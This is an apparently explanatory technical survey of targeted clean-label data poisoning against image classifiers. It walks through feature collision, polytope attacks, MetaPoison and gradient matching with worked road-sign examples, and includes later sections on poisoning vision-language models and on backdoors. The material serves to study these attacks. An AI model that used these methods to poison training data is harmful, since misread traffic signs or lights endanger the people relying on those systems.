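This is a weighted average of x̂ and b. If λβ = 0.1 and the forward step has raised a pixel from its base value of 190 to 200, the backward step lowers it to about 199.1. Over many rounds, a pixel stays far from its base value only if the forward step keeps pushing it there, so the changes end up in the pixels where they affect the features most. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation* (Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk, 2014) describes the general scheme, which treats the two parts of an objective separately.

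### How one poison moves the boundary

Suppose an extractor represents each sign by a single feature. In the training data, speed-limit signs have the value 1 and stop signs the value 5. The target is an unusual stop sign, perhaps faded or half in shade, with the value 3.5. A last layer trained on clean data puts its boundary at 3, the midpoint between the classes, so it classifies the target correctly.

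The attacker alters a photograph of a speed-limit sign until its feature rises from 1 to 3.6. An annotator still sees a speed-limit sign and labels it as one. The clean model would call it a stop sign, since 3.6 is above the boundary at 3, so training on it has to move the boundary. The new boundary is 4.3, midway between the nearest examples on either side, which are the poison at 3.6 and the stop signs at 5. The model now classifies the target, at 3.5, as a speed-limit sign. It still classifies ordinary stop signs, at 5, correctly, so a test on ordinary pictures would not reveal the error.

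The midpoint rule is a simplification with a theoretical basis. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Training a last layer on frozen features is essentially logistic regression, but convergence is very slow, so a real last layer would stop somewhat short of the midpoint.

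According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the attack succeeds only if the poison's distance to the target in feature space is smaller than its margin, which is its distance from the new boundary. In the example, the distance to the target is 0.1 and the margin is 0.7. The attack often fails on networks the attacker does not know because a different feature extractor may place the same two images far apart.

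With a single feature, the boundary can only slide, and no poison could cause a target at 5 to be misclassified without also affecting the ordinary stop signs there. With two features, the boundary can also rotate. In a simple example, the second feature is 0 for all the clean training pictures, and the target is a stop sign at (5, 3.9), with an ordinary first feature and an unusual second one. The clean boundary is the line where the first feature equals 3. An attacker then adds a poisoned picture at (5, 4) with the label "speed limit". The boundary with the widest margin becomes the line where the first feature minus the second equals 3. It still passes through (3, 0) but has turned by 45 degrees. For the target, this difference is 1.1, which puts it on the speed-limit side, while the ordinary signs at (1, 0) and (5, 0) stay on their original sides. Real extractors produce hundreds or thousands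 of features, so a boundary can turn in many directions without changing how ordinary pictures are classified.

### Dogs and fish

Shafahi and colleagues tried this on InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They froze the extractor, which produces 2,048 features, and trained a new last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They removed test pictures that also appeared in the training data, which left 698 dogs and 401 fish.

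Each of these 1,099 pictures served as the target in one trial. Each trial used a single poison, made from a test picture of the other class. Making the poison took at most 1,000 rounds of the two steps, and ended sooner if the features of poison and target came within 3 units of each other, the smallest distance between any two training pictures. The poison was then added to the 1,800 clean training pictures, and the last layer was trained again from random values.

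The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials. The retrained models put the targets in the wrong class with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test pictures was 99.5% before the attack and fell by 0.2% on average, and by 0.4% at most. The average drop is about two pictures out of 1,099, and the target may well be one of them.

To see how poisoning changed the model, the researchers measured the angle between the last layer's weights after clean training and after poisoned training. The decision boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. They think this early rotation suggests that the attack may succeed even if the developer's training settings are not ideal for it.

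The result also held when a firm limit of ε = 2/255, which keeps the changes hardly visible, replaced the pixel penalty. It held too in a three-class version with 900 added pictures of cats and 100 randomly chosen targets.

Shafahi and colleagues caution that 100% success is not generally possible. Their last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures. Because there were more weights than pictures, and no duplicate pictures, some set of weights fit every training label, including the poison's, and training reached it. If the pictures greatly outnumber the weights, there may be no way to fit the poison's label without misclassifying other pictures, and training can leave the poison on the wrong side of the boundary.

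For the version with cats, they count three times as many weights, 6,144, against 2,700 pictures, and infer that additional classes can help the attacker. This count somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra weights, because the number of conditions they must satisfy also grows. Each picture's class must now outscore two others instead of one. Even so, the layer fit all its training pictures.

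A classifier whose last layer is trained on a few hundred pictures of newly introduced signs is much like the dog-and-fish classifier. The comparison fails if the developer also trains on tens of thousands of older sign pictures, so the 100% success rate is little evidence of how well the attack would work in that case. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) later ran tests on ten classes in *SAGE*, and feature collision against a known, frozen extractor succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials.

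### The earlier attack on the same task

Shafahi and colleagues chose dogs and fish because Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had already attacked the same network on the same task. An influence function estimates how a slight change to one training picture would alter the retrained model's loss on a test picture. Koh and Liang repeatedly nudged a training picture's pixels in the direction that raised the loss on the target test picture, and retrained the last layer after each nudge.

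Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures changed the prediction for 335 of 591 targets, or 57%. Altering two changed it for 77%, and altering ten changed it for all but one.

The comparison between 57% and 100% is not quite fair, however, because Shafahi and colleagues allowed larger changes to the picture. Koh and Liang required the altered picture to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, which limits each change to less than one brightness level. Shafahi and colleagues present their limit of 2/255 as the one Koh and Liang used, but it permits changes of two full levels. The higher limit may therefore explain part of the improvement. But saving one of Koh and Liang's pictures in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the attack, so a poisoned picture that an outsider can upload needs at least slightly larger changes than theirs.

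Koh and Liang's alterations moved the pictures in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class, but in feature space by about as much as that average distance. They expected the attack to become harder as the number of training examples grows, which agrees with the caveat about 2,048 weights and 1,801 pictures.

### When every layer can change

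The boundary's rotation depends on the feature extractor being frozen. Shafahi and colleagues next attacked a reduced version of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images while letting all layers train. The network had already learned the ten classes before they fine-tuned it for ten passes at a very low learning rate.

A single poison failed when the target was an airplane and the base image was a frog. The optimisation had made the poison's features match the target's before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the decision boundary had hardly moved, the poison was back among the frogs, and the target was still among the airplanes.

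Their explanation is that the poison exploits imperfections in the early layers' filters. It differs from an ordinary frog image only by a faint pattern tuned to those filters. When the extractor is frozen, training can correct the error on the poison only by moving the boundary. When the filters can change too, a small adjustment to them cancels the pattern's effect, and the poison's features become those of a frog again. In the one-feature example, the poison moves from 3.6 back towards 1, while the target stays at 3.5 and the boundary at 3.

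To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image before running the two steps:

new b = 0.3t + 0.7b.

They call this overlay of the target, at 30% opacity, a watermark. It gives the poison some of the target's real shapes and colours, so filters that learned to ignore these in the poison would also ignore them in the target. They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, because an adjustment that separates one frog from the airplane may not separate 50 dissimilar frogs from it.

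These additions made the attack work by moving the target's features across the boundary instead of rotating the boundary, which still turned by only fractions of a degree. As training moved the poisons' features back towards the frogs, the target's features moved with them. In the one-feature example, the boundary stays at 3 and the target moves from 3.5 to below 3. A developer who compared the last layer with one trained on clean data could in principle notice a rotation of 23 degrees, but would find almost no difference in this case.

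The attack was also less reliable. With a bird as the target and 50 dog images as poisons, it succeeded in about 60% of 30 random trials. The rate rose with the number of poisons, which ranged from 1 to 70, and was lower when the overlay had 20% opacity. The victim fine-tuned on the whole CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 pictures, so 50 poisons were about 0.1% of the data, nearly twice the share in the dog-and-fish experiment, where one poison was added to 1,800 clean pictures.

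For one target image, an airplane, Shafahi and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time. The attack failed without the overlay, without the optimisation, and when all the poisons came from the same base image. One target is weak evidence that all three parts are necessary, but *MetaPoison* (2020) reports a comparison with the same method that confirms the overlay is needed.

*MetaPoison* also shows that poisons can change a target's class without colliding with it in feature space. Its method simulates two steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poisons according to their effect on the target after those steps. Under the same fine-tuning conditions, it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons, and it also succeeded without an overlay. In the example the paper plots, the target crossed the boundary even though the poisons' features were well away from its own before fine-tuning.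 A check that looks only for training images with the wrong neighbours in feature space could therefore miss such poisons.

### Is a 30% overlay still a small change?

An overlay at 30% opacity is not a small perturbation by the usual measure, because it changes each pixel by 30% of the difference between the two pictures. Where the base image has a value of 200 and the target a value of 50, the pixel changes by 45 levels, more than five times the 8 levels that a budget of 8/255 permits. To stay within that budget, the two pictures could differ by at most 26 levels at any pixel, and few pictures of different things are that similar.

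The attack may still be clean-label if an honest annotator would keep the original label. Shafahi and colleagues judge that at 30% opacity an unsuspecting annotator would almost certainly label their small pictures "frog", but that at 50% the overlay becomes noticeable. They concede that the frogs with airplanes in them do not always look clean, and that the dogs with birds in them look better. They add that an annotator does not know which target to look for and does not see all the poisons side by side. They base this on their own impression, not on a test with annotators.

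Some evidence suggests that annotators are easy to fool. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected what 16 attacks produced and missed over 86% of the poisons with altered features and correct labels. But the figure is not specific to overlays, and many poisons are much fainter than a 30% overlay.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) criticise the original attack for enforcing no limit on the change to any pixel, and they show a picture of a cat that it made unrecognisable. Their reproduction of the attack, with the overlay, succeeded in 92% of trials, but in only 7% when they limited every pixel change to 8/255. Most of the attack's strength against a fully trainable network thus came from alterations larger than a careful attacker would want to make. Quiring and Rieck used image scaling to hide an overlay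 of the same opacity, which also suggests that they did not expect the overlay to go unnoticed on its own.

An overlay might be harder to hide on a road sign than on an animal. A speed-limit sign is mostly plain white, so the letters of a stop sign would show faintly across it, although dirt or a reflection could explain some marks. Shafahi and colleagues suggest instead placing the target where it looks natural, such as an airplane in the background of a frog picture. Similarly, a photograph of a speed-limit sign with a stop sign further down the road would look ordinary. But this would not help against a classifier that receives each sign already cropped from the frame, because cropping would remove the stop sign in the background.

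### Why unusual targets are easier

The stop sign at 3.5 was an easy target because it already lay close to the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues expected outliers to be easier targets in general, because an outlier lies far from the other training pictures of its class and the model can change its answer for it without changing many others. To test this, they attacked the 50 airplanes that the network classified correctly but with the least confidence, using 50 poisons each time. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes.

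If the 53% comes from 30 trials, like the paper's other figures for random targets, it represents 16 successes, compared with 35 out of 50 for the outliers. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They trained 100 models on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, each from a different starting point, and recorded how well each model did on every test picture after each of 40 passes through the training data. Each picture's score is its average over all passes and models. A high score means that the models recognised the picture early and consistently, and a low score means that their answers wavered.

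They then ran feature collision against a frozen extractor, with poisons making up 1% of the fine-tuning data. The attack succeeded on 1.2% of the high-scoring targets and 28.4% of the low-scoring ones. At the end of all 100 clean runs, the model classified every one of these targets correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished the two groups. Averaging the success rate over random targets hides this difference, as does reporting a single success on a target the attacker could choose.

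The clean model's average confidence in the intended class was 14.2% for targets where the attack succeeded and 1.2% for those where it failed. A target takes a smaller change to the model to be misclassified as a speed-limit sign if the clean model already gives that class some confidence.

However, high confidence in the correct class does not guarantee safety. Xu and colleagues used a different poisoning attack, on networks trained from scratch, to compare two groups of airplanes that the finished model classified with over 99.8% confidence on average. The attack succeeded in 46.8% of trials on the airplanes with high scores and in 90.5% on those with lower scores. Shafahi and colleagues selected their outliers by final confidence, which may be one reason they found only a modest advantage.

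On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each, the score had no consistent relation to the success of the two attacks that Xu and colleagues tried. They suspect that the models had too few pictures per class to learn in a stable way. Rare road signs also have few training pictures, so a developer might be unable to tell which of them are most exposed. An attacker can search for a vulnerable stop sign if any misread one will do, but does not have that choice when targeting a particular junction.

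## Poisons made for networks the attacker cannot see

Feature collision works only if the attacker's copy of the feature extractor matches the victim's. In the one-feature example, the poison's value of 3.6 put the target, at 3.5, on the wrong side of the boundary. A network with different filters would respond differently to the same pixel changes and might give the poison a value of only 1.8. The boundary would then lie midway between 1.8 and 5, at 3.4, and the target would still be classified as a stop sign.

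A poison at p puts the boundary at (p + 5)/2, which is beyond the target whenever p is greater than 2, so the poison can miss the target's value by almost 1.5 and still work. But an attacker who cannot see the victim's network doesn't know whether the miss will be 0.1 or 1.7, and in a real network the target moves too.

In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues studied an attacker who does not know the victim network's weights or, in the hardest tests, its architecture, and cannot send it images to see how it classifies them. They give autonomous vehicles as an example of such a closed system. Poisoning is harder than evading a finished model, whose decision boundary is fixed, because the poisoner has to predict the boundary the victim will have after training on the poisons.

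### Colliding in several networks at once

One obvious remedy is to train several substitute networks and make the poisons collide with the target in all of them. Write f_i for the feature extractor of substitute i, t for the target and x_j for poison number j. The attacker then minimises

Σ_i Σ_j ‖f_i(x_j) − f_i(t)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖².

The division keeps a network whose features happen to be large numbers from dominating the sum.

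Making a poison collide with the target in every substitute network is hard with small changes, because each network produces hundreds or thousands of features and the poison has to match nearly all of them. The optimisation often does this by making parts of the target visible in the poison. When Zhu and colleagues attacked a photograph of a fish with pictures of hooks, the fish's tail became visible in one poison and almost the whole fish in another, which an annotator might well notice. Even a collision in every substitute does not guarantee one in the victim's network.

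### Surrounding the target

Their alternative, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target in feature space instead of on top of it. It uses a property of linear classifiers. Suppose that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features,

f(t) = c_1 f(x_1) + … + c_k f(x_k), where no c_j is negative and c_1 + … + c_k = 1.

The points that satisfy this condition form the convex hull of the poisons. For two poisons the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. If the target lies in the hull, every last layer that assigns all the poisons to the intended class also assigns the target to that class.

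The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the intended class and q any other class. At a point z in feature space, the score of p exceeds the score of q by

d(z) = (w_p − w_q) · z + (b_p − b_q).

If the last layer assigns every poison to p, then d is positive at each f(x_j). Because the weights c_j add up to 1, they also average the constant b_p − b_q correctly, so

d(f(t)) = c_1 d(f(x_1)) + … + c_k d(f(x_k)).

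The right-hand side is a sum of positive numbers multiplied by nonnegative weights that are not all zero, so it is positive. The same holds for every other class q, so p has the highest score at the target.

Conversely, if the target lies outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons. A last layer with that boundary fits the poisons and still classifies the target correctly, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the other training pictures.

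To put the target in the hull, the attacker minimises

½ Σ_i ‖f_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(x_j)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

over both the poisons and the weights, with every pixel change limited to ε. The weights c_ij can differ between substitutes, so the target may sit near one poison in one network and between two others in the next. This leaves more freedom than a collision, and the target's outline is much fainter in the finished poisons.

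Each round of the optimisation first holds the pictures fixed and finds the best weights for each substitute by forward-backward splitting, which the original feature collision attack also used. It then takes one gradient step on the pictures and limits every pixel change to ε. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 rounds.

They also used dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons and scales up the rest to compensate. Developers normally use it during training, but here it stays on while the attacker makes the poisons, so each substitute network is slightly different in every round. The attacker gets the variety of a much larger collection of networks without storing them, and the poisons cannot depend on a few particular neurons.

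Picturing the method as a triangle in a plane makes it look more reliable than it is. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a feature space that has hundreds, so in a network the attacker has not seen, the target will almost never lie exactly in the hull, and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhu and colleagues argue that a near miss is often enough. If the attack tolerates a miss of up to some distance ρ, a collision succeeds only when the target is within ρ of a single poison, whereas Convex Polytope also succeeds when the target is within ρ of any point in the hull.

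### Fifty frogs and eight networks

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained all the networks on the same 48,000 pictures, then fine-tuned the last layer of each victim network on 500 new ones, 50 from each class. Five of the 50 ships were poisons, with ε = 0.1. In each of 50 attacks, the target was a different frog that the attacker wanted classified as a ship.

The attacker had 18 substitute networks, from six architectures with three dropout settings each. Six of the eight victims had the same architectures as the substitutes but different random starting values, so they were grey-box tests. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, were black-box tests. ResNet18 was a rather lenient test because the substitutes included its larger relative, ResNet50.

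Feature collision never succeeded on more than half of the frog images, even when it used the whole set of substitute networks. Convex Polytope succeeded on close to half or more of them against most victim networks.

These conditions favour the attacker. The poisons were 1% of the fine-tuning data but 10% of the ship pictures. An ε of 0.1 lets each colour value change by about 25 levels out of 255, three times the 8 levels that many later studies allow. The researchers also chose training settings that made the victims fit all 500 pictures closely. They regard this as normal practice, and the attack depends on it, because if the last layer misclassifies the poisons, there is no guarantee of how it will classify the target.

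When the victims trained all their layers, the attack almost always failed. It never succeeded on ResNet50, although the attacker's substitute networks included that architecture. It did best on ResNet18, a weaker network that was not among the substitutes. A capable network can learn to tell the altered ships from the frog, much as AlexNet separated a single altered frog from an airplane.

The remedy was to surround the target at several depths of the network, not only in the final features. The attacker splits each substitute network into blocks and sums the same objective over the blocks' outputs. In this test, the change raised success to more than 60% on the four architectures that the substitutes covered. GoogLeNet, which they did not cover, remained very hard to attack.

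### Putting the target at the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a flaw in the objective. It drops to zero as soon as the target enters the hull, so nothing in the optimisation moves the target further in. The target usually ends up just inside the edge, where a small difference between networks can push it out.

Suppose three poisons have features (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the target is at (0.2, 0.2). The target is inside the triangle, with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which satisfies Convex Polytope's objective. If the victim's network places the target (−0.3, −0.3) away from where the substitute did, relative to the poisons, it lands at (−0.1, −0.1), outside the triangle. A target at the centroid, about (1.33, 1.33), would move to (1.03, 1.03) and stay inside. It could shift by up to 0.94 in any direction without leaving the triangle,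 whereas the target near the corner can leave after a shift of just over 0.2.

Bullseye Polytope therefore fixes all the weights at 1/k and minimises

½ Σ_i ‖f_i(t) − (1/k) Σ_j f_i(x_j)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖².

In the example, this expression is zero only when the target is at the centroid. Unlike in a collision, only the average of the poisons has to match the target. The three poisons above can stay where they are, although each is at least 1.9 away from a target at the centroid.

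To test whether the improvement came from making the weights equal or just from fixing them, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights, from very uneven to nearly equal. The more even sets generally did better, especially on architectures the attacker had not used, which is good support for the geometric explanation. In Convex Polytope, by contrast, the optimised weights became uneven almost from the start, and some of the five poisons contributed little.

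Aghakhani and colleagues also offer a more abstract argument for equal weights. Training shuffles its data, so the victim network's output depends on which poisons are in the set and not on their order. A theorem about functions of sets then implies that the output depends only on the average of some transformation of the poisons. They concede that this transformation need not be the feature extractor f, so the argument makes equal weights plausible but does not prove them best.

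Centring helps even when the attacker knows the network, so its advantage over feature collision does not come only from better transfer between networks. Xu and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope on a known, frozen extractor. It succeeded on 94.7% of the targets that were hard for clean models to learn and 49.8% of those that were easy. Feature collision did far worse on both groups, possibly because matching every poison to the target is harder than matching their average to it.

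### How much the centring gained

Fixed weights also save a lot of time, because Convex Polytope spends about 15 of its 17 hours per target finding weights. In the last-layer test, 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes with Bullseye Polytope and 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope.

Dropout makes it hard for the optimisation to converge, because the features change with every random draw, which moves the centre that the poisons have to hit. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore averaged the features over three draws in each round. This version, which produced their best-known figures, beat Convex Polytope by 7.44 percentage points in last-layer fine-tuning, taking 88 minutes per target, and by 26.75 points in end-to-end fine-tuning, taking 98 minutes. With a single draw, the end-to-end gain was 18.25 points.

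The 7.44 points are an average over the whole optimisation, so they partly reflect how much sooner the new method reaches its level. After 800 rounds, the single-draw version succeeded in 42.5% of tests and Convex Polytope in 37.25%. The end-to-end comparison stopped both methods after 1,500 rounds to save time, possibly before the slower one had finished improving. Still, attackers also have limited time, so a method that does better in a twelfth of the time is a real improvement.

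In the end-to-end test, the three-draw version gained about 24 points on average on MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, none of which were among the 12 substitutes. None of the methods transferred to GoogLeNet. Aghakhani and colleagues agree with the earlier explanation that its structure differs too much from the substitutes. GoogLeNet had been among the substitutes in the last-layer test but not in this one, so the failure also reflects the attacker's choice of substitutes. An attacker who guesses the wrong family of networks can fail completely and would not find out until the classifier was in use.

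### Poisons, pixel changes and classes

Aghakhani and colleagues also varied the attacker's resources in last-layer fine-tuning, using a single dropout draw and 800 rounds. With ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded in 28% of tests with three poisons, 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.75% with ten. With 25 poisons, half of the ships in the fine-tuning set, it succeeded in 75%.

Adding more poisons helped because they could outnumber the genuine frogs that lay close to the target in the fine-tuning data. In the failed attacks, the last layer fit these frogs rather than the poisons, sometimes even classifying a poison as a frog. The additional poisons generally did not bring the poisons' average closer to the target. A developer who has many ordinary pictures resembling the target is therefore harder to attack than one with only a handful of examples of a new sign.

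The effect of larger pixel changes levelled off quickly. The following results are for five poisons.

| Limit ε | In levels out of 255 | Attack success | Poisons that the victim assigned to their own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 4.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 33.0% | 82.3% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 40.4% | 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 42.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 51.0 | 39.8% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 43.3% | 86.1% |

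At 0.01, the victims classified nearly all the poisons as ships, presumably because the ship images had hardly changed and so had no effect on the target. Above 0.05, a higher limit did not improve the match between the poisons and the target, and the small differences in success are probably chance. The 0.03 row is the most useful for judging the danger because it is close to the common budget of 8/255. Aghakhani and colleagues admit that their poisons contain noticeable noise at 0.1. At 0.03 the distortion is much weaker, and the attack still succeeds in a third of the tests.

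Frogs and ships were a fairly typical pair. Aghakhani and colleagues ran the three-draw version on all 90 combinations of true and intended class, with five targets each, and it succeeded in 40.83% of tests, compared with 47.25% for frogs as ships. Success varied widely between pairs. The attack got dogs classified as cats in 31 of 40 tests, but frogs as airplanes in only 5. If signs behave similarly, an attacker may find it much easier to get one speed limit sign classified as another than to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. This is a guess, because the experiments tested animals and vehicles, not signs.

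### When the training pictures differ

In all the tests so far, the attacker trained the substitute networks on exactly the same pictures that the victim's feature extractor was trained on. An outsider cannot do this if a carmaker trained its extractor on private footage.

Both groups therefore repeated the last-layer attack with substitutes whose training pictures differed from the victim's. Victims and substitutes each learned from 2,400 pictures per class, with either half or none in common. With half in common, Bullseye Polytope still beat Convex Polytope by 5.82 points, or by 9.27 with five dropout draws. With none in common, the advantage almost disappeared, and both methods succeeded in only 20–25% of tests.

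Aghakhani and colleagues describe the second condition as much more restrictive than researchers usually assume, but it is still easier for the attacker than a real attack on a car would be. The two sets of pictures had no image in common, but both came from CIFAR-10, so they shared the same ten classes, image size and collection method. A carmaker's footage would differ from an outsider's street photographs in lens, camera height, resolution and country. The 20–25% is therefore better read as optimistic for an attacker who has to guess the training data. The attacker also had many substitute networks, and transfer was much weaker in independent retests that allowed only one.

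If the carmaker started from a public network, the attacker only has to guess which one it chose and how many layers it retrained.

### Newer attacks on fine-tuned models

Later work has tried to make poisons less dependent on one expected outcome of training. Retraining on the same poisoned data can produce many different models. At each step, the method in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) therefore searches near the attacker's retrained model for the weights with which the poisons work worst, and improves the poisons for those weights. The search covers only one architecture, but the poisons also became more effective on others.

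Much of the recent research concerns vision-language models. Developers often build these on public components, so an attacker may not need the poison to transfer between networks. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose image encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning. In one test, they altered pictures of low-fuel dashboard lights so that the encoder gave them the features of check-engine lights, with ε = 8/255, and paired them with truthful descriptions. After fine-tuning on 3,500 clean examples and about 50 of these, the model described more than 80% of unseen check-engine lights as low-fuel lights, so the error was not limited to a single target image.

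In that test the attacker knew the image encoder. The researchers then made poisons on two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA's. These poisons worked less well on LLaVA, but adding more of them raised the success rate in almost every case. The original poisons still worked after JPEG compression in three of four tasks, which matters if an attacker plants the images through a public website.

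Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, made a vision-language model call red traffic lights green. They attacked direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning in which each example consists of a picture, a question and two answers, one marked as better. In a poisoned example, the picture shows a green light, the question is what colour it is, and "green" is correctly marked as better than "red". The attacker changes only the picture's pixels, by at most 8/255.

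The method works on the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights. Let T be the model's average preference for the answer "red" over "green" on pictures of red lights, g_t the gradient of T with respect to the weights, and g_p the gradient of the training loss on the poisons. A small training step of size η on the poisons changes T by about

−η g_t · g_p.

The attacker adjusts the pixels until g_p aligns as closely as possible with the direction of g_t. Training on these correctly labeled pictures of green lights then reduces T and makes the model more likely to call a red light green, without requiring a feature collision.

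With 2% of the preference data poisoned, the model Qwen3-VL-2B identified 98% of unseen red lights as green and still answered correctly for 97.2% of green ones. Random noise of the same strength produced the error in 1% of cases, and feature collision, the method *Shadowcast* had relied on, in 2.2%. Both studies also tried to make a model mistake pictures of Donald Trump for pictures of Joe Biden. Feature collision succeeded in over 95% of cases when *Shadowcast* fine-tuned LLaVA on descriptions with somewhat under 2% of the data poisoned, but in 12.5% when Jian and Yang used preference training on Qwen with 2% poisoned. The models also differ, so the training method may not fully explain the gap.

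Jian and Yang report that their poisons transfer between models, but the 98% figure is for an attacker who has the starting weights. It is much weaker evidence about the risk to a company that trains its own model and keeps the weights private.

Backdoors transfer to unseen networks more easily than targeted poisons do. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports success rates of 94–100% in black-box tests, including tests where the poisoned images kept their correct labels. This is probably because the attacker also controls the image when the classifier is used, whereas a targeted poison has to affect an image the attacker cannot change. *CBV* (2026) also assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's vision-language model and publishes a poisoned dataset for others to download.

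Even backdoors work less well across very different architectures. *IU* (2026) describes a faint trigger made with a convolutional network that worked well on another convolutional network but only partly on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to each other. Evasion attacks show a similar gap. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), pictures altered to fool four convolutional networks at once succeeded on those four more than 99% of the time and on a standard vision transformer 32.2% of the time. Zhu and Aghakhani used only convolutional substitutes and victims, so their success rates may be too high for a car whose software uses a transformer. An attacker who suspects that it does can add transformers to the substitutes, though this takes more computation.

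## The same attacks under ordinary training conditions

Feature collision and the polytope attacks both start from a feature extractor that already exists when the attacker makes the poisons, which training from scratch does not provide. The early attack papers also often left out the random cropping and mirroring that most developers apply to their training images. Two attacks from 2020 were designed for training from scratch, and a benchmark from the same year tested six attacks under the same ordinary training conditions.

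### Poisoning as two nested problems

Write F(x; θ) for the class scores that a network with weights θ gives to picture x, L for the loss, t for the target and p for the intended class. The attacker looks for pixel changes, none larger than ε, that minimise

L(F(t; θ*), p),

where θ* are the weights that minimise the sum of L(F(x; θ), y) over all training pictures x and their labels y, poisons included.

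In the upper problem, the attacker tries to lower the loss on one target image that is not in the training data. In the lower problem, the victim trains the model as usual. The two levels lower different losses, whereas with error-minimising noise they lower the same one. Because the victim's training loss never includes the target, the attacker has to design the poisons so that training on them also lowers the loss on the target.

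Computing an exact solution is infeasible for deep networks. To learn how one pixel affects the outcome, the attacker would have to trace its influence through the whole training run. For example, 200 passes through 50,000 pictures in batches of 125 take 80,000 steps. The answer would also hold for only one run, because the victim's starting values and the order of the pictures are random.

### Looking two steps ahead

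*MetaPoison* keeps the lower problem but shortens it to two training steps. From weights θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀) and θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁),

where L_train is the training loss on clean and poisoned pictures together and α is the step size. The attacker then measures the loss on the target at θ₂ and traces it back through both steps to the pixels of the poisons. This gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the target moves towards the intended class two steps later.

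The researchers say they stopped at two steps because the first few steps already contain most of the useful information and numerical errors grow with each additional step. Looking many steps ahead would also fit the poisons to one particular training run.

The poisons have to work at every stage of training, so the attacker averages the result over 24 networks, each at a different stage. After every change to the poisons, each network trains for one more pass, and a network that reaches the last stage restarts from new random values. Making 500 poisons this way took about six hours on one graphics processor.

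In the main test, the researchers trained the victim networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures poisoned. They chose ten targets for each pair of classes and trained six networks for each target. The attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. The success rate fell most steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although a single altered dog picture among 50,000 pictures was occasionally enough against ResNet20. The poisons were slightly more visible than usual because the researchers allowed a small colour shift on top of the standard 8/255 limit on pixel changes.

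These victim models were trained without cropping or mirroring, but adding both lowered the success rate only somewhat. Transfer between architectures depended on the direction. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other networks, while those made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20. An attacker with enough resources would therefore benefit from using a strong network as the substitute.

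The researchers also tried Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on an uploaded dataset without revealing the architecture or settings. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poisoned dog images made using ResNet20 and had the service train 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. That is only a handful of models, so the rate is imprecise, but the result shows that the attack can work on a system the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker did know the rest of the training set, which an outsider usually would not.

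### Matching gradients

*MetaPoison* has to run training steps on clean and poisoned data for many networks, which takes too much computation on large datasets. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) present a method that needs less. They observe that an attacker who could insert the target image itself under the wrong label would have an easy task, because training on it would directly lower the attacker's loss. They therefore design their poisons to change the weights much as this mislabelled image would.

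Let g_t be the gradient of L(F(t; θ), p) with respect to the weights, and g_p the sum of the training gradients of the poisons. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression reaches zero when they point the same way. It does not depend on their lengths, which vary widely during training. Jian and Yang's later attack on a vision-language model relies on the same alignment. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling during training if the victim's steps are small enough and the alignment stays positive at nearly all of them. But the attacker aligns the gradients only for the weights of one already trained network, and the clean images tend to push the weights the other way. The case for the method therefore rests on measurements, in which the average alignment stayed positive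 throughout for a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data but turned negative for one trained on clean data.

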